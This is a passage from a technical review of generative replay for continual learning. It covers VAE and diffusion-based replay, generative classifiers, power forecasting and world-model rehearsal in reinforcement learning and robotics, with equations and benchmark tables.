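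The lower layers must be frozen for the method to work. Replayed features skip these layers, so replay cannot keep them from forgetting. If the lower layers changed during the fifth batch, the same photograph of a beaver would produce different features afterwards, but the decoder would still generate the old ones, so replayed beavers would no longer match real ones.

### What each change contributed

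Brain-inspired replay, the full method from 2020, combines internal replay with the merged network, soft targets, a mixture prior and a gated decoder. Van de Ven and colleagues added each of these five changes separately to plain generative replay and also removed each one from the full method. Internal replay had the largest effect, whether it was added or removed. In the class-incremental test on CIFAR-100, the gain from all five changes together was larger than the sum of their separate gains.

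When the batch was known, the full method prevented almost all forgetting and beat EWC, SI and LwF, and removing any one component made little difference. The class-incremental score was 21.5 per cent, and adding SI raised it to 34.4 per cent, compared with 54.1 per cent for joint training.

SI alone scored 8.4 per cent, barely above the 8.0 per cent of an unprotected network, but adding it to replay raised the score by 12.9 points, almost as much as the 13.5 points that replay had gained without it. As on permuted MNIST, the two methods seem to make up for each other's weaknesses. The merged network also helped slightly when the two were combined, since the score with a separate generator was 33.4 per cent.

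### Measuring samples that nobody can look at

People can't judge 1,024 generated features by eye, as they can a generated digit. The usual numerical scores don't apply directly either, because they rely on Inception, a standard image network that can't take features from the middle of a different network as input. Van de Ven and colleagues replaced Inception with a classifier built on the same frozen layers and trained on all 100 classes at once. Images enter this classifier at the bottom and generated features enter above the frozen layers, so it represents both in the same space. They computed three measures from 10,000 generated samples.

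The modified Inception score uses only the probabilities $p(y \mid x_g)$ that this classifier assigns to each generated sample $x_g$, and their average $p(y)$:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x_g)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

It ranges from 1 to 100, where 100 would mean that every sample clearly belonged to one class and that all the classes appeared equally often.

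The modified Fréchet distance compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the real samples ($r$) with those of the generated ones ($g$) in the last hidden layer:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

In one dimension this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real data has a standard deviation of 1, a generator with the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.25. A generator with the right standard deviation and a mean that is off by 0.5 also scores 0.25, so the same score can mean that the samples lack variety or that they are slightly wrong.

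Precision and recall curves can. The method sorts 10,000 real and 10,000 generated feature vectors into 20 clusters and records the share of real vectors $P(\omega)$ and of generated vectors $Q(\omega)$ in each cluster $\omega$. For a range of values of $\lambda$ it then computes

$$\text{precision} = \sum_\omega \min\big(\lambda P(\omega),\, Q(\omega)\big), \qquad \text{recall} = \sum_\omega \min\big(P(\omega),\, Q(\omega)/\lambda\big).$$

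If the real data falls equally into two clusters and the generator only produces samples from one, then at $\lambda = 2$ the precision is 1 and the recall is 0.5, so everything it makes is realistic but half the data is missing. If the real data is all in one cluster and the generator splits its samples equally between that cluster and an empty one, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ the precision is 0.5 and the recall is 1.

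Brain-inspired replay produced better samples than plain replay on the Inception score and the Fréchet distance, and internal replay accounted for a substantial part of the improvement. Precision-recall curves showed similar gains in precision and recall. The comparison somewhat favours internal replay because it measures quality close to the space where the internal generator was trained, whereas the pixel generator was trained to match pixels. Still, the classifier receives replayed images through the same frozen layers, so this is the space that matters for replay.

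Khan, Cygert and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Through the Past*, found that generated features were still far from real ones after the encoder mapped both into latent space. They added two penalties to brain-inspired replay. One pushes the encoder to give a reconstruction the same code as the original, and the other keeps the new encoder's codes close to the old encoder's. They also pass each generated sample through the old encoder and decoder several times before replaying it. This cycling reduced the distance between generated and real codes up to a point. A few passes lowered the classifier's accuracy, but more passes raised it significantly.

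Cycling should help because the encoder moves a stray code back towards the region where it puts real data. But it may also make the samples less varied. In the linear VAE, if each pass draws a new code, the variance of the codes falls from 1 towards $1/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho = 1 - \beta\sigma^2/\lambda$ and $\lambda$ is the variance of the data along one direction. For a direction of variance 4 with $\beta\sigma^2 = 1$, that is 0.57, so the samples lose over 40 per cent of their variance. Khan and colleagues recommend searching for the best number of passes for each dataset.

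They tested the method on mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of 84-by-84 photographs. The network learned 50 classes first and then two at a time. Accuracy averaged 48.9 per cent over all 26 stages, compared with 43.8 per cent for brain-inspired replay with SI. These averages include the early stages, when the network has little to forget, so they aren't comparable with the final score of 34.4 per cent on CIFAR-100.

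### What frozen features cost

The pretrained, frozen layers beneath internal replay limit how well it can work. Van de Ven and colleagues pretrained theirs on CIFAR-10, whose images closely resemble those of CIFAR-100, and froze them before the first task. They expect the frozen layers to limit learning on images unlike natural photographs, and other kinds of input, such as sound, would need their own pretrained layers. Khan and colleagues pretrain on the 50 classes of the first task, which avoids outside data but requires half the classes to be available at once.

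*Generative Replay for Equilibrium Propagation* (Cook, Sassatelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of pretrained layers matters. Its main model is a Hopfield network, which gives its answer by settling into a resting state. A frozen copy of the network generates the replay features by settling from a random start. On split CIFAR-10, this method scored 56.1 per cent with features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 83.4 per cent with features from a network pretrained on CIFAR-10. The second network had already learned to tell apart the same classes that the Hopfield network was supposed to learn one batch at a time.

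The same thing happened on ten ImageNet classes with a network pretrained on ImageNet, where the Hopfield network reached 72.6 per cent with no protection against forgetting and 77.4 per cent with replay. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining and testing on the same task made their method almost redundant. A high score for replay on pretrained features therefore means little without the score of an unprotected network on the same features.

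### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models in the same loop

Many researchers expected GANs to make better replay generators than VAEs because GANs produce sharper images. In ten-task experiments by Lesort and colleagues, replay from an ordinary GAN clearly beat replay from a VAE on digits and clothing. They estimate that on both datasets, replay from the GAN worked about as well as storing roughly 100 images per class.

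In *An empirical comparison of generators in replay-based continual learning*, Dzemidovich and Gepperth (2022) found the opposite. When they trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, final accuracy was 95.3 per cent with a VAE, 93.7 with a Wasserstein GAN and 66.5 with an ordinary GAN. The Wasserstein GAN is a more stable variant, but it took at least five times as long to train. When they trained on 0 to 8 and then only on 9, accuracy was 93.3 per cent with the VAE, 69.2 with the Wasserstein GAN and 10.1 with the ordinary GAN, which means it had lost everything except the 9s. The GANs produced some of the old digits far more often than others.

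The two studies differ in ways that could account for this. Dzemidovich and Gepperth chose not to tune their generators, because tuning to a whole sequence of tasks would require data from tasks that haven't arrived yet. Their learning rate for the GANs was also five times that of Lesort and colleagues. The number of tasks matters too, because a generator copies old data only once with two tasks but nine times with ten, and a VAE's blur can build up with each copy. A VAE is probably the safer choice for a short sequence when tuning isn't possible, and a well-trained GAN is probably better for a long sequence of simple images.

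In another experiment, Dzemidovich and Gepperth trained the network on all ten digits, then only on more 1s for up to three extra rounds. Accuracy with the VAE was 94.6 per cent after one extra round, 85.6 after two and 80.8 after three, and the Wasserstein GAN did about as badly. Because retraining on data the network had already learned damaged its performance, they conclude that replay should include a test for whether incoming data is new, so that the network can skip data that isn't.

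Neither study settles the question for photographs, where diffusion models have since become the usual choice. García-Santaclara and colleagues describe several in their review of earlier work. In DDGR, the classifier steers the diffusion model towards the images needed for rehearsal. SDDGR starts from a pretrained text-to-image model and refines its samples repeatedly. A pretrained generator can already produce images of most objects, so it has much less to learn from each task and less to forget.

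Diffusion models sample more slowly than VAEs because they run their network once for every denoising step, while a VAE runs its decoder once. *Deep Generative Continual Learning using Functional LoRA* uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion, and trains a separate set of additional weights for each class. It reports higher classification accuracy than earlier diffusion-based methods, with less memory and faster sampling.

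### Using the VAE as the classifier

A VAE too weak to draw a convincing cat may still be able to recognise one. The generative classifier, which beat generative replay on split MNIST, picks the class whose VAE makes the image most probable. By Bayes's rule, that is the best answer if all classes are equally common. The probability itself is the integral over all codes that makes VAEs hard to train, but for a given image the encoder points to the codes that matter. Drawing $S$ codes $z_s$ from the encoder for class $y$ gives the estimate

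$$p(x \mid y) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{p_y(x \mid z_s)\; p(z_s)}{q_y(z_s \mid x)},$$

where $p_y$ is the decoder's distribution, $q_y$ the encoder's and $p$ the prior. The division corrects for having drawn the codes from the encoder and not from the prior.

Van de Ven and colleagues compared this with other methods that store no data, each with about as many parameters in total as generative replay. CORe50 contains frames from short videos of ten kinds of object, and the network trained on each frame only once, one at a time. The methods worked on raw pixels for CIFAR-10 and on pretrained features for CIFAR-100 and CORe50, except that pixel-level replay generated whole images. The table gives class-incremental accuracy in per cent.

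| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.7 | 8.0 | 18.7 |
| Pixel-level replay | 17.2 | 9.2 | not tested |
| Brain-inspired replay | not tested | 21.5 | 60.4 |
| Brain-inspired replay with SI | not tested | 34.4 | 62.7 |
| Streaming LDA | 38.4 | 44.5 | 70.8 |
| One VAE per class | 56.0 | 49.6 | 70.8 |
| Joint training | 82.1 | 54.1 | 71.9 |

The generative classifier beat the best form of replay by 15 points on CIFAR-100 and came within 5 points of joint training. On CIFAR-10 it reached 56 per cent from raw pixels, although an ordinary classifier had learned almost nothing from samples from the same VAEs. On CIFAR-100, a classifier trained on samples from the per-class VAEs reached 33.8 per cent, against 49.6 per cent when the VAEs were used directly as the classifier.

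These VAEs can classify well even though they generate poor images, because classification only requires the right VAE to fit a real image better than the others. Blur common to all of them therefore largely cancels out. The latent codes also come from the encoder, which avoids the gaps in latent space that spoil samples from the prior.

With 100 classes and the 10,000 codes per class that van de Ven and colleagues used, classifying one image at test time takes a million passes through a decoder. With a single code per class, accuracy was still 45.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 50.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, but on CORe50 it fell from 70.8 to 61.0 per cent.

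Streaming LDA may be the most instructive method in the table. It stores the average feature vector of each class and a single covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that records how the features vary together, and it uses these to compute linear boundaries between classes. It has no generator and does no replay, yet it beat brain-inspired replay with SI by 10 points on CIFAR-100 and matched the VAEs on CORe50. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that it is itself a generative classifier, with a normal distribution in place of each VAE. When the pretrained features already separate the classes, a few stored averages can prevent most of the forgetting that replay was meant to prevent.

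Later methods have taken this further. In 2023, McDonnell and colleagues reported about 92 per cent accuracy on split CIFAR-100 for RanPAC, which stores no images. It expands the features of a large pretrained network with a random projection, then classifies using class averages corrected for correlations between features. The score isn't comparable with those in the table, because the pretrained network is far stronger and had already trained on ImageNet photographs of many of the same kinds of object. No method clearly leads among those that store no data, since recent scores depend at least as much on the pretrained features as on how each method prevents forgetting. Where such features exist, though, a VAE that replays images as pixels is no longer competitive.

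### Where VAE replay is still in use

In work on internal features, VAE replay now appears mostly as a baseline. Cook and colleagues compared it with their own method for a Hopfield network on split CIFAR-10, using a VAE to generate features like those from an ImageNet-pretrained network. VAE replay reached 50.5 per cent, compared with 21.9 for no protection, 76.6 for replay of stored features and 82.7 for joint training. Their own method did better than VAE replay and needed no second network, which is useful because they want to run it on low-power analogue chips.

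VAEs work better on data with a few dozen numbers per example, where there is no texture to lose. The delay-prediction system for 6G networks uses them on such data. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (He, Uhrweiller and Sick, 2026) provides the most thorough recent test, covering 95 electricity producers and consumers in one region over about 23 months. The model predicts the power of each from 23 inputs, 13 describing the weather forecast and 10 the time.

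The system's data isn't divided into labelled tasks. A VAE compresses the 23 weather inputs into a code of 12 to 18 numbers, and a second network predicts power from the code. An example counts as new if either its reconstruction or its prediction is much worse than usual, and the system updates once enough new examples have accumulated. For replay, it draws codes from the prior, and the saved decoder and predictor turn each code into weather inputs and a matching power value. One small network therefore compresses the inputs, detects when they change and generates the old ones, which is a good reason to choose a VAE here over a model that can only generate.

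He and colleagues compared this with two methods based on EWC and three kinds of replay from stored data. The errors below are for power as a fraction of each unit's rated or peak value, averaged over all 95 units. The last column gives the increase in error on the first 104 days, relative to the original model.

| Method | Error on data from the update period | Error on the following 31 days | Increase in error on the earliest data |
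|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.157 | 0.165 | none |
| VAE replay | 0.046 | 0.152 | 34% |
| Stored replay, random choice | 0.086 | 0.159 | 108% |
| Online EWC | 0.116 | 0.140 | 206% |
| EWC with replay of familiar recent data | 0.112 | 0.135 | 208% |
| Training on all data | 0.037 | 0.142 | not reported |

VAE replay retained earlier learning far better than the other methods, including stored replay. Part of its lead may come from more frequent updates. Its two networks always update together and did so 13.5 times on average, while the predictor under stored replay updated about 7 times. He and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its error on the update period, so the first column makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

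The EWC methods forgot far more but predicted the next month better, and even beat a model trained on all the data. He and colleagues suggest that forgetting outdated patterns helped because the relation between weather and power was drifting. The differences in that column are small next to the variation between units, which has a standard deviation of about 0.08, but they point to a limit of replay. It preserves old behaviour whether or not that behaviour is still correct, and no improvement in the generator would change this. The problem is less likely to arise with photographs of animals, whose labels stay correct, than with power data, where a factory's response to cold weather may change when it installs a new boiler.

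## Replaying experience in reinforcement learning and robotics

In power forecasting, each replayed example is one weather input with a matching power value, but a robot or game-playing program produces its data as a sequence, in which each action changes what it sees next. Its policy is the rule that chooses its actions, usually a neural network that takes an observation, such as a camera image, and outputs an action. In reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a reward, a number that measures success, and training changes the policy to collect more reward. A trajectory is an ordered record of observations and actions, sometimes with rewards. A rollout is a trajectory produced by running a policy in the real environment or in a learned model of it.

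The data a generator must produce depends on which network has to keep its abilities. A network that only compresses images needs only old observations. A policy also needs the action that the old policy would have taken for each observation. A model that predicts the environment needs sequences in which each observation follows from the previous observation and action. Reinforcement learning on replayed data also needs rewards.

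### Replaying only what the agent sees

An agent often learns faster if its policy receives a short code instead of raw pixels, and a VAE's encoder can supply that code. When the environment changes, the VAE trains on new scenes and forgets how to encode the old ones. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2018) used replay to prevent this in *Continual State Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning using Generative Replay*. Their agent moved around a simulated two-dimensional room and saw a strip of 64 coloured pixels. It had 500 steps to collect edible items worth 10 points each. The items were red in the first room and green in the second.

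They trained the VAE on 500,000 observations that the agent collected in the first room by acting at random. For the second room, they generated another 500,000 by sampling from the VAE's prior and trained the same VAE on these and 500,000 new real ones. They then trained a fresh policy in each room. The table shows the average final reward over five runs.

| Input to the policy | Room 1 | Room 2 |
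|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 92.3 | 124.0 |
| Codes from a VAE trained on room 1 only | 121.3 | 111.8 |
| Codes from a VAE trained on room 1, then room 2 | 96.6 | 172.5 |
| The same, with generative replay | 112.9 | 257.0 |

Replay recovered about two thirds of the reward lost in room 1. The gain was larger in room 2, which Caselles-Dupré and colleagues attribute to better features from learning both rooms. Replay preserved only the encoding. Each policy started from scratch and trained for 2 million steps in its own room, so the agent had to return to room 1 and learn to collect the red items again.

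Ordinary training schedules had given the VAE poor reconstructions or poor samples, so the researchers started with a weight of 1 on the KL term and multiplied it by 0.9995 after every batch. At 128 images per batch, the weight falls to about 0.14 after one pass through the data and below 0.0001 after five. The generated strips looked realistic, although a KL term this weak should spoil the samples. The early batches may already have put the codes near the prior, and a strip of 64 pixels is easy to generate.

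### Detecting a changed environment

Generative replay usually needs someone to announce each new task. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *S-TRIGGER*, developed the same system further and tested more thoroughly how it notices a change for itself. A VAE reconstructs unfamiliar scenes badly, so a jump in its reconstruction error suggests a new environment. The agent collects ten error values from the familiar environment and ten from the current one, each an average over 20 episodes. It compares the two groups with Welch's t-test, a standard test of whether two groups have the same mean:

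$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/N}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average errors, $s_1$ and $s_2$ their standard deviations, and $N = 10$. If the averages are 0.0014 and 0.0010 and both standard deviations are 0.0002, then $t$ is about 4.5. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 times in 10,000. The system starts replay when that probability is below 1 in 100. (The 2019 text states the rule the wrong way round, but the 2018 appendix has it right.)

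In 5,000 trials with the two rooms, the test caught every real change and raised a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of the cases without a change. A familiar obstacle in a new place doesn't set it off, because the VAE can already reconstruct the obstacle. But the test detects only changes in appearance. If the red items became poisonous without changing colour, the reconstruction error would stay the same and the test would miss the change. The experiments also covered only sudden changes, and each group of errors takes 200 episodes to collect.

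A harder test used sequences of three random mazes with different layouts and colours, where fruit added 10 points and poison subtracted 10. The items grew larger from maze to maze. On the one sequence used for reinforcement learning, policies with replay scored 140 in the first maze, 150 in the second and 276 in the third. Without replay they scored 74, 80 and 251, and with a VAE trained on all three mazes at once they scored 161, 250 and 263. Replay nearly doubled the reward in the first two mazes, but in the second it still fell 100 points short of training on all the mazes at once.

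### Replaying whole rollouts

In *Continual Learning Using World Models for Pseudo-Rehearsal*, Ketz, Kolouri and Pilly (2019) replayed complete sequences. Their agent contains a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. A VAE compresses each 64-by-64 game image into a code of 32 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts the next code, the reward and whether the game ends. A small policy network chooses the action from the code and that memory.

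The predictor outputs a mixture of $G$ normal distributions for each number $i$ in the next code:

$$p(z_{t+1,i}) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \Pi_{g,i}\; \mathcal{N}\big(z_{t+1,i} \mid \mu_{g,i}, \sigma_{g,i}^2\big)$$

The weights $\Pi_{g,i}$ give the probability of each component. If an enemy may turn left or right, the mixture can represent both possibilities, whereas a single prediction would average them and show the enemy flying straight ahead.

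To create replay data, Ketz and colleagues saved copies of the predictor and the policy after each period of training and ran them together without the game:

1. Draw a random code from the VAE's prior and a random action, and start with an empty memory.
2. Let the saved predictor produce a distribution for the next code, and draw a code from it. The predictor also supplies the reward and the end-of-game signal.
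3. Let the saved policy choose an action for the new code.
4. Feed the code and action back into the predictor and repeat.

The new predictor then trains on one simulated rollout for every real one. After every 30,000 real frames, the policy trains on 30,000 simulated ones, learning to copy the saved policy's action probabilities. Replay does not use a decoder, so decoder blur never enters the replayed data.

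The researchers trained the agent on three Atari games, returning to each game three times in random order. Across ten random orders, replay kept the predictor's error lower on every game. Replay clearly improved the policy on only one game, River Raid. On Tutankham the agent earned almost no reward with or without replay, and on Crazy Climber the two results did not differ significantly.

Two features of the design limit the conclusions these results support. The researchers trained the VAE on images from all the games beforehand and never changed it, so the image model could not forget. They also divided the policy's scores by a temperature of 0.01 before copying, which made the targets close to hard labels. At that temperature, two actions whose scores differ by 0.05 get probabilities of 99.3 and 0.7 per cent.

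The method also did not control how much of the replay came from each game. In a supplementary test with six games, the predictor's error rose less on games that appeared more often in the simulated rollouts, with a rank correlation of −0.58. Unconditional VAEs have the same problem of missing classes with digits, although here the generator must keep producing a whole game.

### Replaying the features a policy uses

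*System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Sur, Faber and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which a player commands many units at once. The agent's six tasks were small scenarios that involved collecting minerals or fighting. It alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, one policy learns the current scenario by ordinary reinforcement learning. In the "sleep" phase, a second policy learns to imitate the first while rehearsing earlier scenarios.

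A VAE generates hidden features for rehearsal, much as internal replay does for photographs. The previous sleep policy labels each set of features with action scores, and the new sleep policy trains to reproduce them. The method does not need linked sequences of observations because imitation works on one observation at a time. The sleep policy also helps with new scenarios by choosing more than 80 per cent of the actions at the start of a wake phase, and its share falls below 20 per cent by the middle.

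Sur and colleagues tried two schedules and expressed rewards as a fraction of what an agent trained on a single scenario achieves.

| | Two scenarios, three times each: no replay | With replay | Six scenarios, once each: no replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on all scenarios at the end | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Reward on scenarios already learned | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
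| Reward on scenarios not yet learned | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Hours per training phase | 3.5 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 9.0 |

Replay helped when the agent saw each scenario once and hurt slightly when scenarios were repeated, probably because an agent that gets to practise again needs rehearsal less. Replay took about 2.6 times as long in both cases. A separate measure of forgetting varied too much between runs to show a clear advantage for replay.

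The generated features also went out of date, because this agent's feature extractor can change, unlike the frozen lower layers of the photograph classifier. Sur and colleagues observed this drift and could reduce it by keeping some real examples. Their experiments used stored examples alongside generated ones, so the gain did not come from the VAE alone.

### How errors grow along a rollout

A generator that draws separate images makes separate mistakes. In a rollout, each prediction is the input to the next. Suppose every step has an independent 2 per cent chance of going wrong, for example by letting an enemy vanish. The probability that a 50-step rollout contains at least one wrong step is

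$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

If a wrong step makes every later step unusable, about 38 per cent of all steps in these rollouts are unusable, compared with 2 per cent for images generated one at a time. For 200-step rollouts, the figure is 76 per cent. Real errors are not independent. One mistake usually makes another more likely, because the predictor is then working from a situation it never trained on. Some mistakes do correct themselves when the sequence returns to situations like those in its training data.

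The old policy can carry a rollout still further from real experience, because its output for each input also determines what the predictor generates next. Like the old classifier, it gives an output for any input, however strange.

One remedy is to stop feeding the generator's predictions back into it. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) describes a generator that takes the time step as an input and produces that step's sample directly, so an error at step 10 can't affect step 11. The paper reports the best average success rate among continual learning methods on Continual World, a set of simulated robot tasks. Independent samples suit a policy that learns by imitation, but they are less useful for reinforcement learning that adds up rewards over several steps, which is why Ketz and colleagues wanted connected sequences.

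### Small objects that matter

A generated scene can also look right but lack an object the policy needs. In an 84-by-84 frame, a white object of 4 by 4 pixels on a black background covers 16 of 7,056 pixels, or about 0.2 per cent of a pixel-by-pixel loss, but it may be the ball that the player has to hit.

The VAE objective can even favour leaving out the ball. With a decoder noise variance of 1, omitting the ball adds $16/2 = 8$ nats of reconstruction error. The ball can be in any of 81 × 81 positions, so encoding its exact position adds $\ln 6561 \approx 8.8$ nats to the KL term. At equal weights, the loss is lower if the VAE omits the ball. With a variance of 0.5, omitting it would add 16 nats, and encoding it would give the lower loss. If the VAE omits the ball, replay generates scenes without it, and the old policy labels them as if the ball were absent.

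The maze experiment illustrates what happens to an agent when its VAE leaves out small items. The items were smallest in the first maze, and a VAE that then trained on later mazes without replay stopped representing them. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues describe the resulting agent as almost entirely blind in that first maze. The blindness came from forgetting rather than from the pixel loss, and the VAE with replay kept the small items visible. The agent also saw only a strip of 64 pixels, in which an item takes up far more than 0.2 per cent. Generating features from inside the policy network may make the loss of small objects less of a problem, since training for reward encourages the network to represent a small ball.

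### Rehearsing in an inaccurate world model

These errors matter more when an agent learns something new from generated data than when it rehearses a skill. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) measured this difference. They froze a large robot policy and a pretrained world model and trained only a small module, which steers the policy by choosing the random noise that the policy turns into actions. For rehearsal, the world model generates rollouts of old tasks from a few stored first images, and a penalty keeps the module's output on those rollouts close to its earlier output.

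To test the world model's accuracy, the researchers trained policies to imitate demonstrations of eight unfamiliar tasks. Policies trained on the real recordings succeeded 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for those trained on the world model's versions of the same recordings. The model was too inaccurate for learning the tasks but good enough for rehearsal. With imagined rehearsal, the module learned the eight tasks one after another in the simulator and finished with an average success of 74.9 per cent, against 16.9 per cent without rehearsal. Replaying stored real rollouts gave 73.9 per cent and required about 59,000 frames, while imagined rehearsal needed about 400.

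The imagined rollouts were still necessary. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the stored first images, success fell to 36.4 per cent, so the module also needs replay from the middle and end of a task. Unlike the digit classifier that restarted from random weights, the module works with poor replay even though it starts afresh for every task. This is probably because the frozen policy keeps most of the skill and the module only has to learn how to steer it. The world model is never retrained, so its errors cannot accumulate from task to task.

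Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, asked which part of such an agent forgets. The agent, DreamerV3, learns a world model from stored experience and trains its policy on 15-step rollouts inside that model. Nijjer trained it on four small grid puzzles in turn and kept every real observation. On the second puzzle, the final score fell to between 0.25 and 0.51 in the three runs. The world model still distinguished rewarding steps from unrewarding ones on that puzzle as well as before, so it had kept the knowledge the policy had lost.

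Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained the policy inside it, with no further contact with the puzzle. Reinforcement learning did not restore the skill in any of the three runs, but imitating the best quarter of the imagined rollouts restored it in all three. When the agent did this regularly during training, it retained all four puzzles in every run, and later all eight in a longer sequence. On the puzzle it had been forgetting, the score averaged 0.815, compared with 0.684 for imitating the stored real episodes. However, this method does not save storage, because the imagined rollouts start from stored real observations.

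Choosing the best quarter turned out to be difficult. In a puzzle with lava, almost every rollout ended before 15 steps, but the scoring rule went on adding predicted value after the agent had died. Between 10 and 38 per cent of the imitated rollouts had walked into the lava. Nijjer's corrected score is

$$\text{score} = 10\cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0.3] + R + \gamma^{H} p_H V(s_H), \qquad R = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t p_t r_t,$$

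where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $p_t$ the probability that the rollout is still running at step $t$, $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards, $H$ the number of steps and $V$ the estimated value of the final state. The bonus of 10 puts every rollout that actually reaches a reward ahead of those that merely promise one. With this rule, the share of later tests in which the lava puzzle stayed above the pass mark rose from 27, 19 and 42 per cent in the three runs to 95, 100 and 67 per cent.

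### Robots that regenerate their own demonstrations

The 2026 robot studies generate replay data with a world-action model instead of a VAE. This model is a large video generator adapted to predict both future camera images and the robot's actions. A pretrained VAE still compresses the video into codes, but the world-action model generates the codes for replay. The same network is both policy and generator, and it learns by imitating human demonstrations, so replay needs images and actions but no rewards.

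Govind, Reilly and colleagues (2026) present a method called REGEN in *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays*. To rehearse an old task, they give the model that task's written instruction and a real image from the new task. The model predicts 16 steps at a time, continuing from its own predicted images until it estimates that the task is complete. They tested REGEN on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles household objects. The model learned six tasks together and then four more one at a time. The table gives forgetting, the average percentage of a task's original success rate that the robot later lost.

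| Replayed data | Objects | Goals | Spatial layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Generated by REGEN | 26.1 | 44.9 | 17.6 |
| Old policies run in the simulator | 3.0 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Stored demonstrations | 4.8 | 7.2 | −0.3 |

Another table in the same paper gives 38.7 for REGEN on the goals tasks. For spatial layouts, Govind and colleagues started the rollouts from object arrangements of the old tasks, because the model can't show a bowl being picked up if the bowl is missing from its first image. Replaying rollouts of the old policies in the simulator worked almost as well as replaying stored demonstrations, so most of REGEN's remaining forgetting seems to come from flaws in what the model generates. On a real robot with three tasks, forgetting fell from 96.3 to 60.5 per cent.

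Govind and colleagues identify the decay of images over long rollouts as the main bottleneck. The model predicts each image from earlier ones that are already blurred, and quality falls further each time it retrains for a new task. Stopping rollouts at the estimated completion instead of always running for 200 steps raised image quality from 18.4 to 20.3 decibels, reducing squared error by about a third. The actions also fail to match the images. The imagined video showed success in 83 per cent of rollouts, but only 42 per cent succeeded when the researchers executed the same actions in the simulator.

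*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called R²-WAM. After each task, the model generates 40 rollouts, including their first images, from the instruction alone. A vision-language model, guided by one human-marked example per task, finds the point where the task is complete, and the method discards everything after it. Otherwise the robot would rehearse aimless movements, such as grasping a bowl again after putting it down.

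A filter then checks whether the actions fit the video. The old task's environment is no longer available, but the robot's geometry is known, so the researchers run the generated actions on a simulated robot in an empty scene. They compare its motion with the robot's motion in the generated video, both in the image and in three dimensions, and keep the 20 rollouts in which the two match best. The table shows final success on LIBERO's ten spatial tasks.

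| Replayed data | Starts from | Cut at completion | Filtered | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGEN-style rollouts | Real image | Yes | No | 68.0 |
| Raw rollouts | Instruction | No | No | 76.1 |
| Filtered only | Instruction | No | Yes | 70.8 |
| Cut only | Instruction | Yes | No | 80.8 |
| R²-WAM | Instruction | Yes | Yes | 94.0 |
| Stored demonstrations | Real image | Not needed | No | 94.0 |

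R²-WAM's 26-point lead over the REGEN-style method overstates the effect of filtering, because the two methods also start from different images. The REGEN-style baseline is Fang and colleagues' own reconstruction on their model. Filtering adds 13.2 points, raising the score from 80.8 to 94.0. The other 12.8 points separate two unfiltered versions with different starting images, and some of that gap may be chance, since the raw rollouts alone had a standard deviation of 8.7 points across three runs.

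Filtering only selects which rollouts the robot imitates and doesn't change them. If a rollout's video shows the bowl landing on the plate, but its actions would close the gripper beside the bowl, imitating it teaches the robot the wrong movement. In a separate test with 400 rollouts, the actions completed the task in 82.5 per cent of the fifth whose video and actions agreed best and 41.2 per cent of the fifth where they agreed worst. The filter compares only the robot's pixels, so it would miss a bowl that vanishes or slides by itself. It also made little sense without the cut, perhaps because the aimless movements at the end distorted the scores.

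R²-WAM also avoids repeated copying. It generates each task's rollouts once, right after learning the task, and stores them for all later training, whereas REGEN generates them again from a model that has changed since. R²-WAM's stored set therefore grows with every task and holds as many episodes as a buffer of real demonstrations would.

Fang and colleagues also found that ordinary retraining damages a model's actions much more than its images. After training on one more task, the model's success at choosing actions from real images fell to 8 per cent of its original level, while its image predictions kept 78 per cent of their quality score. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because image quality is measured in decibels, which are logarithmic, and a fall from 25 to 19.5 would mean about 3.5 times the squared error. The pattern still agrees with Nijjer's result for a much smaller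 agent, and it explains how a robot that can no longer do a task can still generate a plausible video of it.

Across the four LIBERO suites, R²-WAM averaged 92.7 per cent, against 94.6 with stored demonstrations and 12.5 with no replay. The gap between R²-WAM and stored demonstrations was widest, at 5.2 points, on the suite with the longest tasks, where errors have the most time to build up. On a real robot that learned to make five kinds of sandwich, R²-WAM completed 89.5 per cent of the steps, against 91.8 with stored demonstrations and 28.5 with no replay. Generating and checking the rollouts took about 18 minutes per task on four high-end processors, on top of 1.8 hours of training.
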